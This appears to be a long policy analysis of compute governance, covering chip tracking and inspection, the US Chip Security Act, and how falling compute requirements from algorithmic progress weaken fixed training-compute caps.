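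Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a per cent of the chips in Epoch's count. Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit. Most participation so far has been voluntary, so the tool's record is weak evidence of how well it would work on an owner who wanted it to fail.

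### Inspecting the building

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, read their serial numbers and compare them with the register. This needs no new technology. Nvidia already visits customers after shipment to check that its products are where they should be, and says it will continue.

A count proves that the chips were there that day, but it may not resolve other concerns about the company holding them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that his company had studied all of Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the GPUs. The US Commerce Department nevertheless put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nvidia's count may have been accurate, but the company earns money from selling chips abroad, and a government would have more reason to trust inspectors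 who don't.

For a treaty, Koopmanschap and Barten want something closer to permanent supervision. Inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, cameras would monitor the machines, and instruments outside the chips would measure power use and network traffic. If doubts remained, the chips would have to be turned off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Shutdown is crude but dependable, and it works on chips of any design.

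Ansari argues that tampering with monitoring equipment has to leave traces but need not be impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies roughly the same standard to nuclear material. This standard seems right if the parties to a treaty have time to respond to a violation. It is less reassuring if a single violation could be catastrophic, as Scher and colleagues fear, because the traces appear only after the tampering.

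### Finding out what a chip computes

A chip can stay at its licensed location while someone in another country uses it. Location checks would therefore have missed Chinese developers renting chips overseas, a practice the Commerce Department restricted in a November 2026 rule. Martin reports that the rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

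Knowing who the customer is doesn't reveal what a chip computes. A chip's location rarely changes, but its work may change from minute to minute. Training a language model and answering users' questions both consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers. An inspector might need to see the software and data to tell the two apart with certainty, and these can be a developer's most valuable secrets. Enforcing a compute cap is even harder, because the inspector must work out which operations belong to the same training run and add them up across thousands of chips and several months.

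Ansari's ratings of the main methods show how readiness falls as the measurement gets closer to the computation itself:

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves unknown | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, power and network use | Work on chips that developers own, and totals across providers | Currently deployable |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents the chips, and their stated purpose | What they actually run | Near-term |
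| Power monitoring | Electricity used by a site | Whether the work is AI training | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| Workload classification | Patterns in power, network traffic and chip activity | Whether it works on an uncooperative owner | Currently deployable with cooperation, near-term without |
| On-chip metering | Operations performed by each chip | Whether the meter can resist tampering | Requires R&D |

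Power monitoring is useful mainly for estimating the most computation a site could do. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10 MW facility with about 10,000 H100s, or roughly 1 kW per chip. A site that draws 1 MW could therefore run about 1,000 H100s, which would perform around 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at full rated speed. Power readings can't show whether the owner used that capacity for one large training run, a thousand small ones or a climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

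Workload classifiers do better at recognising what kind of job is running. In cooperative settings they have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. That could still produce many false alarms. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs in a data centre were AI training, and the classifier misclassified 5 per cent of the training jobs and 5 per cent of the rest, it would find 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Ansari adds that researchers have not systematically tested classifiers on owners who try to disguise their work. Training that runs across several sites also weakens any rule based on the size of a single cluster.

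A meter on the chip would come closest to measuring the computation that a cap limits. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can access them too easily for a treaty to rely on them. Small security blocks scattered across the chip could instead stop it from working once it had used up an authorised allowance of computation. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

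Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in late 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. The methods most important to a treaty are also the least mature, and by then the supply chain may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to impose them.

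Inspectors could also check a training run after it finished. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would use the declared code and data to rerun a few stretches of the training and compare the results. A match is good evidence that the developer described this run honestly, but it doesn't rule out undeclared runs. The method therefore works only alongside a reliable count of the chips and some account of how the chips were used.

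### Chips already sold

Factory records would not cover chips shipped before the records began. When an agreement started, most owners would presumably declare the chips they had, and inspectors would have to look for the rest. If declarations covered 99 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count, about 200,000 would be missing, which is twice the upper end of Barnett's range for the number needed to train a frontier model. The missing chips would be much less dangerous spread across thousands of places than together in one, but inspectors wouldn't know which was the case.

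Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, chiefly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster at the proposed limit of 16 unregistered H100s would draw about 1/600 of that power.

Human sources might fill part of the gap, although a small site has fewer employees who could talk. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a separate bill from the Chip Security Act, would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. It has passed the US Senate, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

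Older chips are also harder to monitor once inspectors find them, because a manufacturer can send out new software but can't add a tamper-resistant meter to a finished chip. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia's tool runs on Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, but gives cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and configuration only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin families. For old chips, a treaty would have to rely more on cameras, outside instruments and switching the chips off. If inspectors tracked all new production, the hidden stock would at least stop growing.

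### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require a limited form of chip monitoring. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. FastDemocracy's legislative record, *Chip Security Act*, gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

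In June Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed attaching a version of the Act to the annual defence bill. Its main provisions are:

- The Secretary of Commerce must report to Congress within 210 days on which security mechanisms are practical.
- Within a year, every advanced data-centre AI chip that goes abroad must have a mechanism for checking whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", chiefly a country under a US arms embargo.
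- The mechanism may be an on-site audit, an attestation by a trusted company that controls the chips, a location check by signal, or something else that gives the Secretary significant confidence.
- The Secretary may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.
- Later reviews may lead to stronger mechanisms.

The text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or any physical change to the chips, and it does not cover chips inside the United States. The Secretary may waive the rules if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions are met.

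Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, criticises the text that the committee approved in March in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The text calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman wants random or short-notice ones, as in nuclear inspections. She also objects that the main deadline has slipped from 180 days in the original bill to a year, and that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. The June text is looser in at least one further respect, because it allows but no longer requires the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location a mechanism fails to confirm.

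The Act was close to becoming law by 4 December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill, and that the last lawmaker who needed to approve this did so on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but negotiators had not yet released the final text of this one, and neither chamber had voted on it.

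Even a strict version would do little to enforce a compute cap, because it concerns where exported chips are, not what they compute, and wouldn't cover American developers' domestic data centres. Its supporters also have a different goal. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast says, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race." The most useful part for a future treaty may be the optional record of chips and users. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory for this reason, and she has a point, because a government can't easily reconstruct years of chip movements later.

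### Security, secrecy and cost

Any system that can find every advanced chip is worth attacking. An intruder might learn where a country keeps its computing power and, if the system could also switch chips off, might be able to switch them off too. The Act largely avoids the second danger by not requiring a kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which discusses an earlier draft, notes that the safeguards against new security holes would work "in theory". Nvidia's tool also reduces the danger because it only reads data from the chips. But enforcement is weaker when a system can't stop a chip and can only report that it has gone missing. Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill under which unlicensed chips would not start up, which would strengthen enforcement but give an attacker more to exploit.

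Chip monitoring could also become a form of surveillance. A company in Malaysia may not want its machines reporting to an American firm that helps customers pass US government audits. Supporters can reply that the Act covers data-centre hardware rather than personal computers, and that regulators must allow for foreign privacy laws. This is a fair answer for location checks but a weaker one for checks on use, which would reveal far more about a customer than the city where its chips are.

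The cost to the American government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that the Act's new mandate on private companies would cost them less than $214 million a year. But that figure leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the tracking itself, because US budget rules don't count a condition on an export licence as a mandate.

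Delay may bother companies more. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was willing to adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval. Trade associations want more testing before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the associations are asking for validation at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. The complaint is reasonable, although regulators could start with a few countries. The June text would also let them vary the requirements by region.

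Daley raises a more basic problem, familiar from arms control, which is that a verification system exposes more secrets as it provides more assurance. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, and an inspection also reveals the data centre's size and layout. Proving that a training run obeyed the rules could require the code and the data, which the MIRI draft would make developers hand over. A rival government that receives enough evidence to trust the other side may also learn enough to copy its work.

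Better technology could ease this trade-off. Koopmanschap and Barten point to protocols that would verify a training run without revealing its contents, but Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. A trustworthy meter that reported only total FLOP would also reveal much less than the training code would, if anyone could build one. Of the options that exist today, shutdown comes closest to avoiding Daley's objection, because a chip without power has no computation to reveal. If chips keep running, a leak could undermine the cap itself, because whoever obtained a leading developer's training methods could get more capability out of the chips they were still allowed to use.

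## How falling compute needs weaken a fixed limit

Better methods spread even without leaks, because researchers publish them or rival teams rediscover them. A fixed compute limit therefore weakens every year, which Ansari describes as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute governance. How fast it weakens depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

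### Why the estimates differ

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. A new model usually has a better design, better data and more compute than the one it replaces, so researchers have to work out how much of the improvement came from each.

The standard historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months. Compute needs therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate comes from fitting scaling laws, extended to allow for improving algorithms, to over 200 test results that measure how well models predicted text in two standard collections. It covers only pretraining, and the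 data end before developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, covers later models and a wider range of skills. Most tests of AI are informative for only a year or two, because models soon get nearly everything right. The team therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, so tests that several generations of models have taken can link old models to new ones. They then fitted a simple relationship:

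capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can cut compute by a factor of e^(Δb/k) and still reach the same capability. With k estimated at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

The weak point in the estimate is k. To separate compute from algorithms, the team needed families of models that differed in size but shared a recipe, and they had enough data for only three, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The first two families give yearly factors of about 5 and 4, but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Extra compute added less capability in that family, so k is lower, which attributes more of the whole field's progress to better algorithms. The team is suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason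 to leave it out. With the uncertainty inside each family included, the yearly factor ranges from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50.

A researcher at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, did not use k. The researcher sorted models released between 2023 and 2025 by their average score on ten tests and tracked the smallest amount of training compute that anyone had used to reach each level. That amount fell 16-fold each year for the median level, and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average across the levels. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on tests. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year.

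A critic objected that the result depended on two wasteful models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1. Their developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so matching them with less compute proved little about progress. The MIRI researcher reran the analysis without either model and got 16 and 44. The critic then withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable. The wide spread of results supports this view, since the yearly factor ranges from about 2 to about 30,000 depending on the level of capability. The method may also overstate progress. Developers may have prepared later models for these particular tests, and reasoning models partly make up for less training by using more compute when they answer.

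The researcher and the critic disagreed less than their argument suggests. The researcher predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model released in September 2025 would fall 20-fold within a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. So even the critic expected this measure to fall much faster than 3-fold a year, but doubted that better algorithms would account for all of the fall.

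### Catching up and moving ahead

The 16-fold and 60-fold figures measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Ho and colleagues' 3-fold figure and the Rosetta Stone paper's 6-fold figure are closer to measuring progress at the frontier, meaning how much more developers with nobody to follow can achieve with the same compute. Compute needs should fall faster for followers, who know that the goal is achievable and can often find out roughly how the leader achieved it. Followers can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, a shortcut loosely known as distillation.

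For a compute cap, the relevant rate depends on whether the dangerous capability already exists. Suppose an existing model could help a terrorist build a weapon, and its developer used far more compute than a new treaty allows. The catch-up rate then indicates how soon somebody could reproduce that model under the limit. But if the danger lies beyond anything yet built, as superintelligence does, nobody has a finished model to copy, so the slower frontier rate is a better guide. That rate comes from years of growing compute, though, and might fall under a cap. A worldwide cap should also eventually slow catching up, because it stops anyone from building larger models for others to imitate. Applying the 60-fold rate to superintelligence will therefore probably underestimate how long a cap would stay effective.

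Compute and algorithms have contributed similar amounts to past progress. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more between 2012 and 2023. A rough calculation gives the same ranking if compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and compute accounts for 56 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency instead grows sixfold, compute's share falls to 44 per cent, so the ranking depends on the estimate of efficiency growth.

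*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lets us express the same split as a delay. On its scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the paper estimates that better algorithms would have delivered about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) are 1.05 units apart, an improvement that takes about 1.9 years at the full rate and 3.5 years on algorithms alone. A freeze on compute would therefore have cut the pace of progress roughly in half. But the estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the same improvement could take anywhere from about two years to more than ten.

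### How long a limit lasts

Call the yearly efficiency factor g. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today, then after t years it takes:

C = C₀ / g^t

To find out when the capability will come within reach of a limit L, set C equal to L and solve for t:

t = ln(C₀ / L) / ln g

| Yearly factor g | Tenfold fall, such as 10^25 to 10^24 | Hundredfold fall, such as 10^24 to 10^22 | Thousandfold fall, such as 10^27 to 10^24 |
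|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

In the MIRI draft, the largest run that the treaty would permit uses a hundred times as much compute as the largest that would need no permission, which 16 unregistered H100s could finish in 18 days. After the hundredfold fall, a capability that once required the largest legal run would therefore be available to almost anyone with $500,000 of chips. That would take between one and four years. If the Rosetta Stone paper's full range is right, it could take only 14 months, or it might never happen.

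Because t depends on the logarithm of the limit, each tenfold cut in the limit adds only a fixed amount of time: 2.1 years at g = 3, but less than seven months at g = 60. Scher and colleagues set their limit low partly to leave room for better algorithms. This makes sense if efficiency improves slowly, but it achieves much less if efficiency improves quickly.

The formula also simplifies by treating g as a constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes long periods of small refinements separated by rare changes of architecture, and finds that measured gains differ with the scale of training. Every capability must have some minimum compute requirement, but nobody knows how low it is. A limit might therefore hold for longer than the table suggests and then fail within months when somebody invents a much better architecture.

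### Who benefits from better algorithms

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives a better model to anyone who keeps spending the same amount. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which made the same distinction for methods that need less data.

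Pilz and colleagues measure cost in dollars, so their measure of efficiency also counts cheaper chips. The price of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from better algorithms, and the rest came from chips that performed more operations per dollar. Cheaper chips don't change what a model under a FLOP cap can do, but they mean more people can afford to train one, legally or illegally. GPUs used for machine learning have roughly doubled in performance per dollar every two years. At that rate, and with algorithms improving 6-fold a year, the price of a given capability falls about 8.5-fold a year.

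If a large developer uses 10^26 FLOP for each training run, a small one uses 10^24, and efficiency improves 6-fold a year for both, the small developer can match the large one's original model after 2.6 years. But by then the large developer's 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to 10^28 at the start, so it is still ahead by a factor of 100. Large developers pull further ahead only if they also increase their spending faster than others or keep their best methods to themselves. Pilz and colleagues report that large developers' spending has grown significantly faster.

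If large developers stay ahead, they will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues therefore think that overseeing a few large companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments could use that time to learn what the models can do and prepare for many more people having them. The companies might also use their better models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. Such defence works less well if attack is much easier, as it may be in biotechnology. A terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, and a company having a better one doesn't by itself prevent it.

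Under a cap, the largest developers could no longer stay ahead by buying more chips, but smaller ones would continue to catch up. Under the MIRI draft, developers doing inspected runs near 10^24 FLOP would have a hundredfold compute advantage over anyone working below 10^22 without permission. If a dangerous capability first appeared in an inspected run, the hundredfold column in the table gives the time until uninspected runs could produce it too. Inspectors would have about four years to respond at g = 3 and about thirteen months at g = 60.

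### DeepSeek and the open-weight lag

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer doing a lot with relatively few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that its model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the formula C = 6ND implies about 14 trillion tokens of training text, ten times as much as Chinchilla used. DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, on top of V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculatively estimates 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Within months of o1's release, DeepSeek had come close to it on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

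This is strong evidence for the access effect, though it doesn't give a reliable value for g. The figure for o1 is a guess, some tests overstate R1's ability, and OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked. R1 still needed a lot of compute. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take nearly four months to perform 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times the limit in the MIRI draft. A working chip-monitoring system could have found and stopped that run. But at g = 6, a run producing an equally good model would fit under the limit after about nine months and would need no permission after 3.3 years.

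Epoch AI examines whether developers with a tenth of the frontier's compute can make up the difference through greater efficiency. It doubts that they can innovate faster than richer rivals, who can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does. Copying other companies' innovations helps, but the leading companies can do that too. Distillation looks more promising, because a weaker developer can learn from a stronger model without first building one.

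When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, they kept more of its mathematical ability than its scientific knowledge. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1 against 71.5. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 per cent on MATH but 33.8 on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25. How well a compute cap works depends heavily on whether dangerous skills carry over to small models as well as mathematics does or as badly as scientific knowledge does, and benchmarks like these can't settle that.

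Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. For a student with 32 billion parameters, that is about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in a day and a half. This is far below every FLOP limit in the MIRI draft, although distillation requires a pretrained student and an available teacher. Epoch AI guesses that, overall, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

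The record of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fits that judgement. Their developers mostly have less compute than the leading companies. As of April 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models stayed a roughly constant time behind the frontier, even though the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, which gives a rough idea of the lag, since many developers of open-weight models are Chinese.

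If compute and algorithms both matter, we would expect a constant lag. Suppose that frontier compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute and equally good algorithms would then be ln 10 / ln 24 years behind, or about nine months. If efficiency grew only threefold, the lag would be about eleven months. The actual lag seems to be a bit shorter, and distillation may explain the difference.

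The access effect is clear, and the developers with the most chips have stayed ahead. It is less clear whether their lead is growing, since a constant lag in time is not evidence that it is. Still, Tang Jie, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, and export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to match the scale of the data centres that American companies are building.

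This record is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a cap, since years of clever engineering have not allowed developers with fewer chips to overtake those with more. But it also presents a problem for them, because nobody needs to train the equivalent of a model they can download. The lag also depends on whether companies continue to publish. Meta and Alibaba have both shown signs of becoming less open, while Baidu has become more open.

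### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks fixed compute thresholds are a mistake even when they only decide which models deserve scrutiny. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She was criticizing the thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 US executive order.

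Part of her case is that small models now often outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. These examples are limited as evidence against thresholds because they compare parameter counts, while legal thresholds are set in FLOP. Training a small model on twenty times as much text takes as much compute as training a model twenty times the size on the original amount. But some of the improvement came from better data and methods, which a FLOP threshold would miss.

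Hooker argues more persuasively that little is known about where a threshold should go. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. The executive order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing much more dangerous than earlier ones, so the rule could catch a harmless model. It could also miss a harmful one, because a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

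Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with relative ones. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60 per cent of median income, so it moves as incomes change. This is a sensible way to allocate a regulator's attention, since the workload stays predictable. It would not work for a cap, because a model's rank does not show whether it is safe to build. If every model became ten times more dangerous in a year, their ranks could stay the same.

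### Filters, lower thresholds and their costs

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, which they want to use only as a first filter. They also distinguish better algorithms, which weaken a threshold over the years, from evasion, which is hard at any given moment because, with today's methods, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a worse model. A test of a model's abilities is easier to cheat, because a developer can train the model to do badly on that test while keeping its abilities.

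Others defend thresholds because the alternatives aren't ready. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves. If a threshold only requires registration, a mistake means unnecessary paperwork for some company. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, adds that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, even if some small models beat some large ones. New dangers would therefore probably appear first in models above the threshold.

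These are good defences of a reporting rule, but not of a cap. When a reporting rule misses a dangerous model, regulators don't get a report but can still act if they learn of the danger in another way, whereas a dangerous model that a cap misses is legal. A cap also does more harm when it catches a safe model, because it forbids the model outright.

Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. The EU's AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason. Heim and Koessler want regulators to consider changes at least every couple of months. They think the threshold might need to fall as fast as algorithms improve, but no faster, because society may also get better at coping with a given capability. If defences improve enough, the threshold could rise.

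Lowering a threshold brings in more developers, many of them small companies and universities. Even if the threshold stays fixed, more models will pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would give a regulator even more models to examine, while raising it to keep the workload manageable would let more capable models through. Thresholds written in effective compute would account for better algorithms automatically, but Heim and Koessler advise against them for now because there is no agreed way to measure effective compute and outsiders would need access to a company's secrets to check the result.

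A cap also requires lowering the number of chips a cluster can have without being registered. Suppose governments lower the MIRI draft's main limit to hold the best legal model's capability constant, and want the largest unregistered cluster to still need about five years to match it. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the maximum size of an unregistered cluster would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and about 2 after two years. In the third year, it would fall below a single H100. At 6-fold, it would fall below one H100 in the second year. Chip monitoring would then have to cover individual workstations, which are much harder to find than data centres and belong to many more people.

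### The time a cap could gain

A limit that eventually fails may still be worthwhile if the delay is long enough to be useful. Suppose the danger begins at a thousand times today's effective compute. If compute continues to grow fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, developers will get there in 2.8 years. If compute is frozen but efficiency still improves threefold a year, they will take 6.3 years, so the cap delays them by 3.5 years. The delay falls to 1.7 years if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and to about five months if it improves 60-fold. A cap that also slowed research would delay them longer.

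Three and a half years could be valuable to a government with a plan for them, such as improving its defences against cyberattacks or agreeing on inspections with a rival. But they are far fewer than the decades that Scher and colleagues think alignment might require. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, it would grow about 3.5 billion-fold in twenty years. A fixed limit low enough to offset that growth would rule out useful AI, which is presumably why their draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

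## Whether algorithmic gains themselves need large compute

The estimates of how long a cap could last assume that algorithms would keep improving at their past pace after governments froze compute. That pace comes from years when compute was also growing, so it might not continue under a cap.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether algorithmic gains need large compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes most past gains in efficiency to two changes that help far more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a cap on compute should slow progress considerably. But in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found that researchers had used very little compute to develop about half of the methods behind two leading models, which suggests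 that a cap would slow progress much less.

### Taking a transformer apart

Ho and colleagues measured a rate of progress that adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out where those gains came from. They built a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components, then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

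No single component made a large difference. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave the biggest gain, cutting the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Replacing a simpler, older procedure for adjusting parameters with AdamW, now a standard one, cut it by a factor of 1.67. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function (a simple operation inside each layer) gave a 1.17-fold gain. Changes to the schedule that sets how fast the network learns made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

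The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains implied. The team compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an older component may work worse in a modern model than it did in its original one, because the other components don't suit it. Replacing one component at a time would then exaggerate how much each contributes.

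The team took rough estimates from other papers for improvements they couldn't easily test, such as better training data. Including these raised the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The explanation may be that small models are the wrong place to look. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a power law to each family:

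L = L₀ + a/C^α

The exponent α was about 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so extra compute lowers a transformer's loss faster. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute C:

C_LSTM = k × C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ k × C^1.39

Here k is a constant. Each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to match its loss, so the transformer's advantage increases by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss was lowered. Extrapolating the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

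The other change whose benefit depends on scale is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, which grows both in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but the older one wastes more and more compute in larger runs. By contrast, an early transformer without the later components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the gain from those components barely depends on scale.

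Putting all this together, the team reconstructed the total gain for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

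The shares use a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, so their logarithms add. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent. These figures come from a revised version of the paper; the first version, from November 2025, attributed 91 per cent to the same two changes at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*. The revised total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and better data might explain part of the difference.

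On this account, much of what looks like a steady series of inventions is the growing benefit of two old ones. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018, invented nothing afterwards and only trained larger models. The usual methods would still show algorithms improving every year, because each larger transformer would beat an LSTM by a wider margin. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of the same series of recent models grows by 63 per cent a year measured against LSTMs, but not at all measured against ordinary transformers.

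### How far to trust the extrapolation

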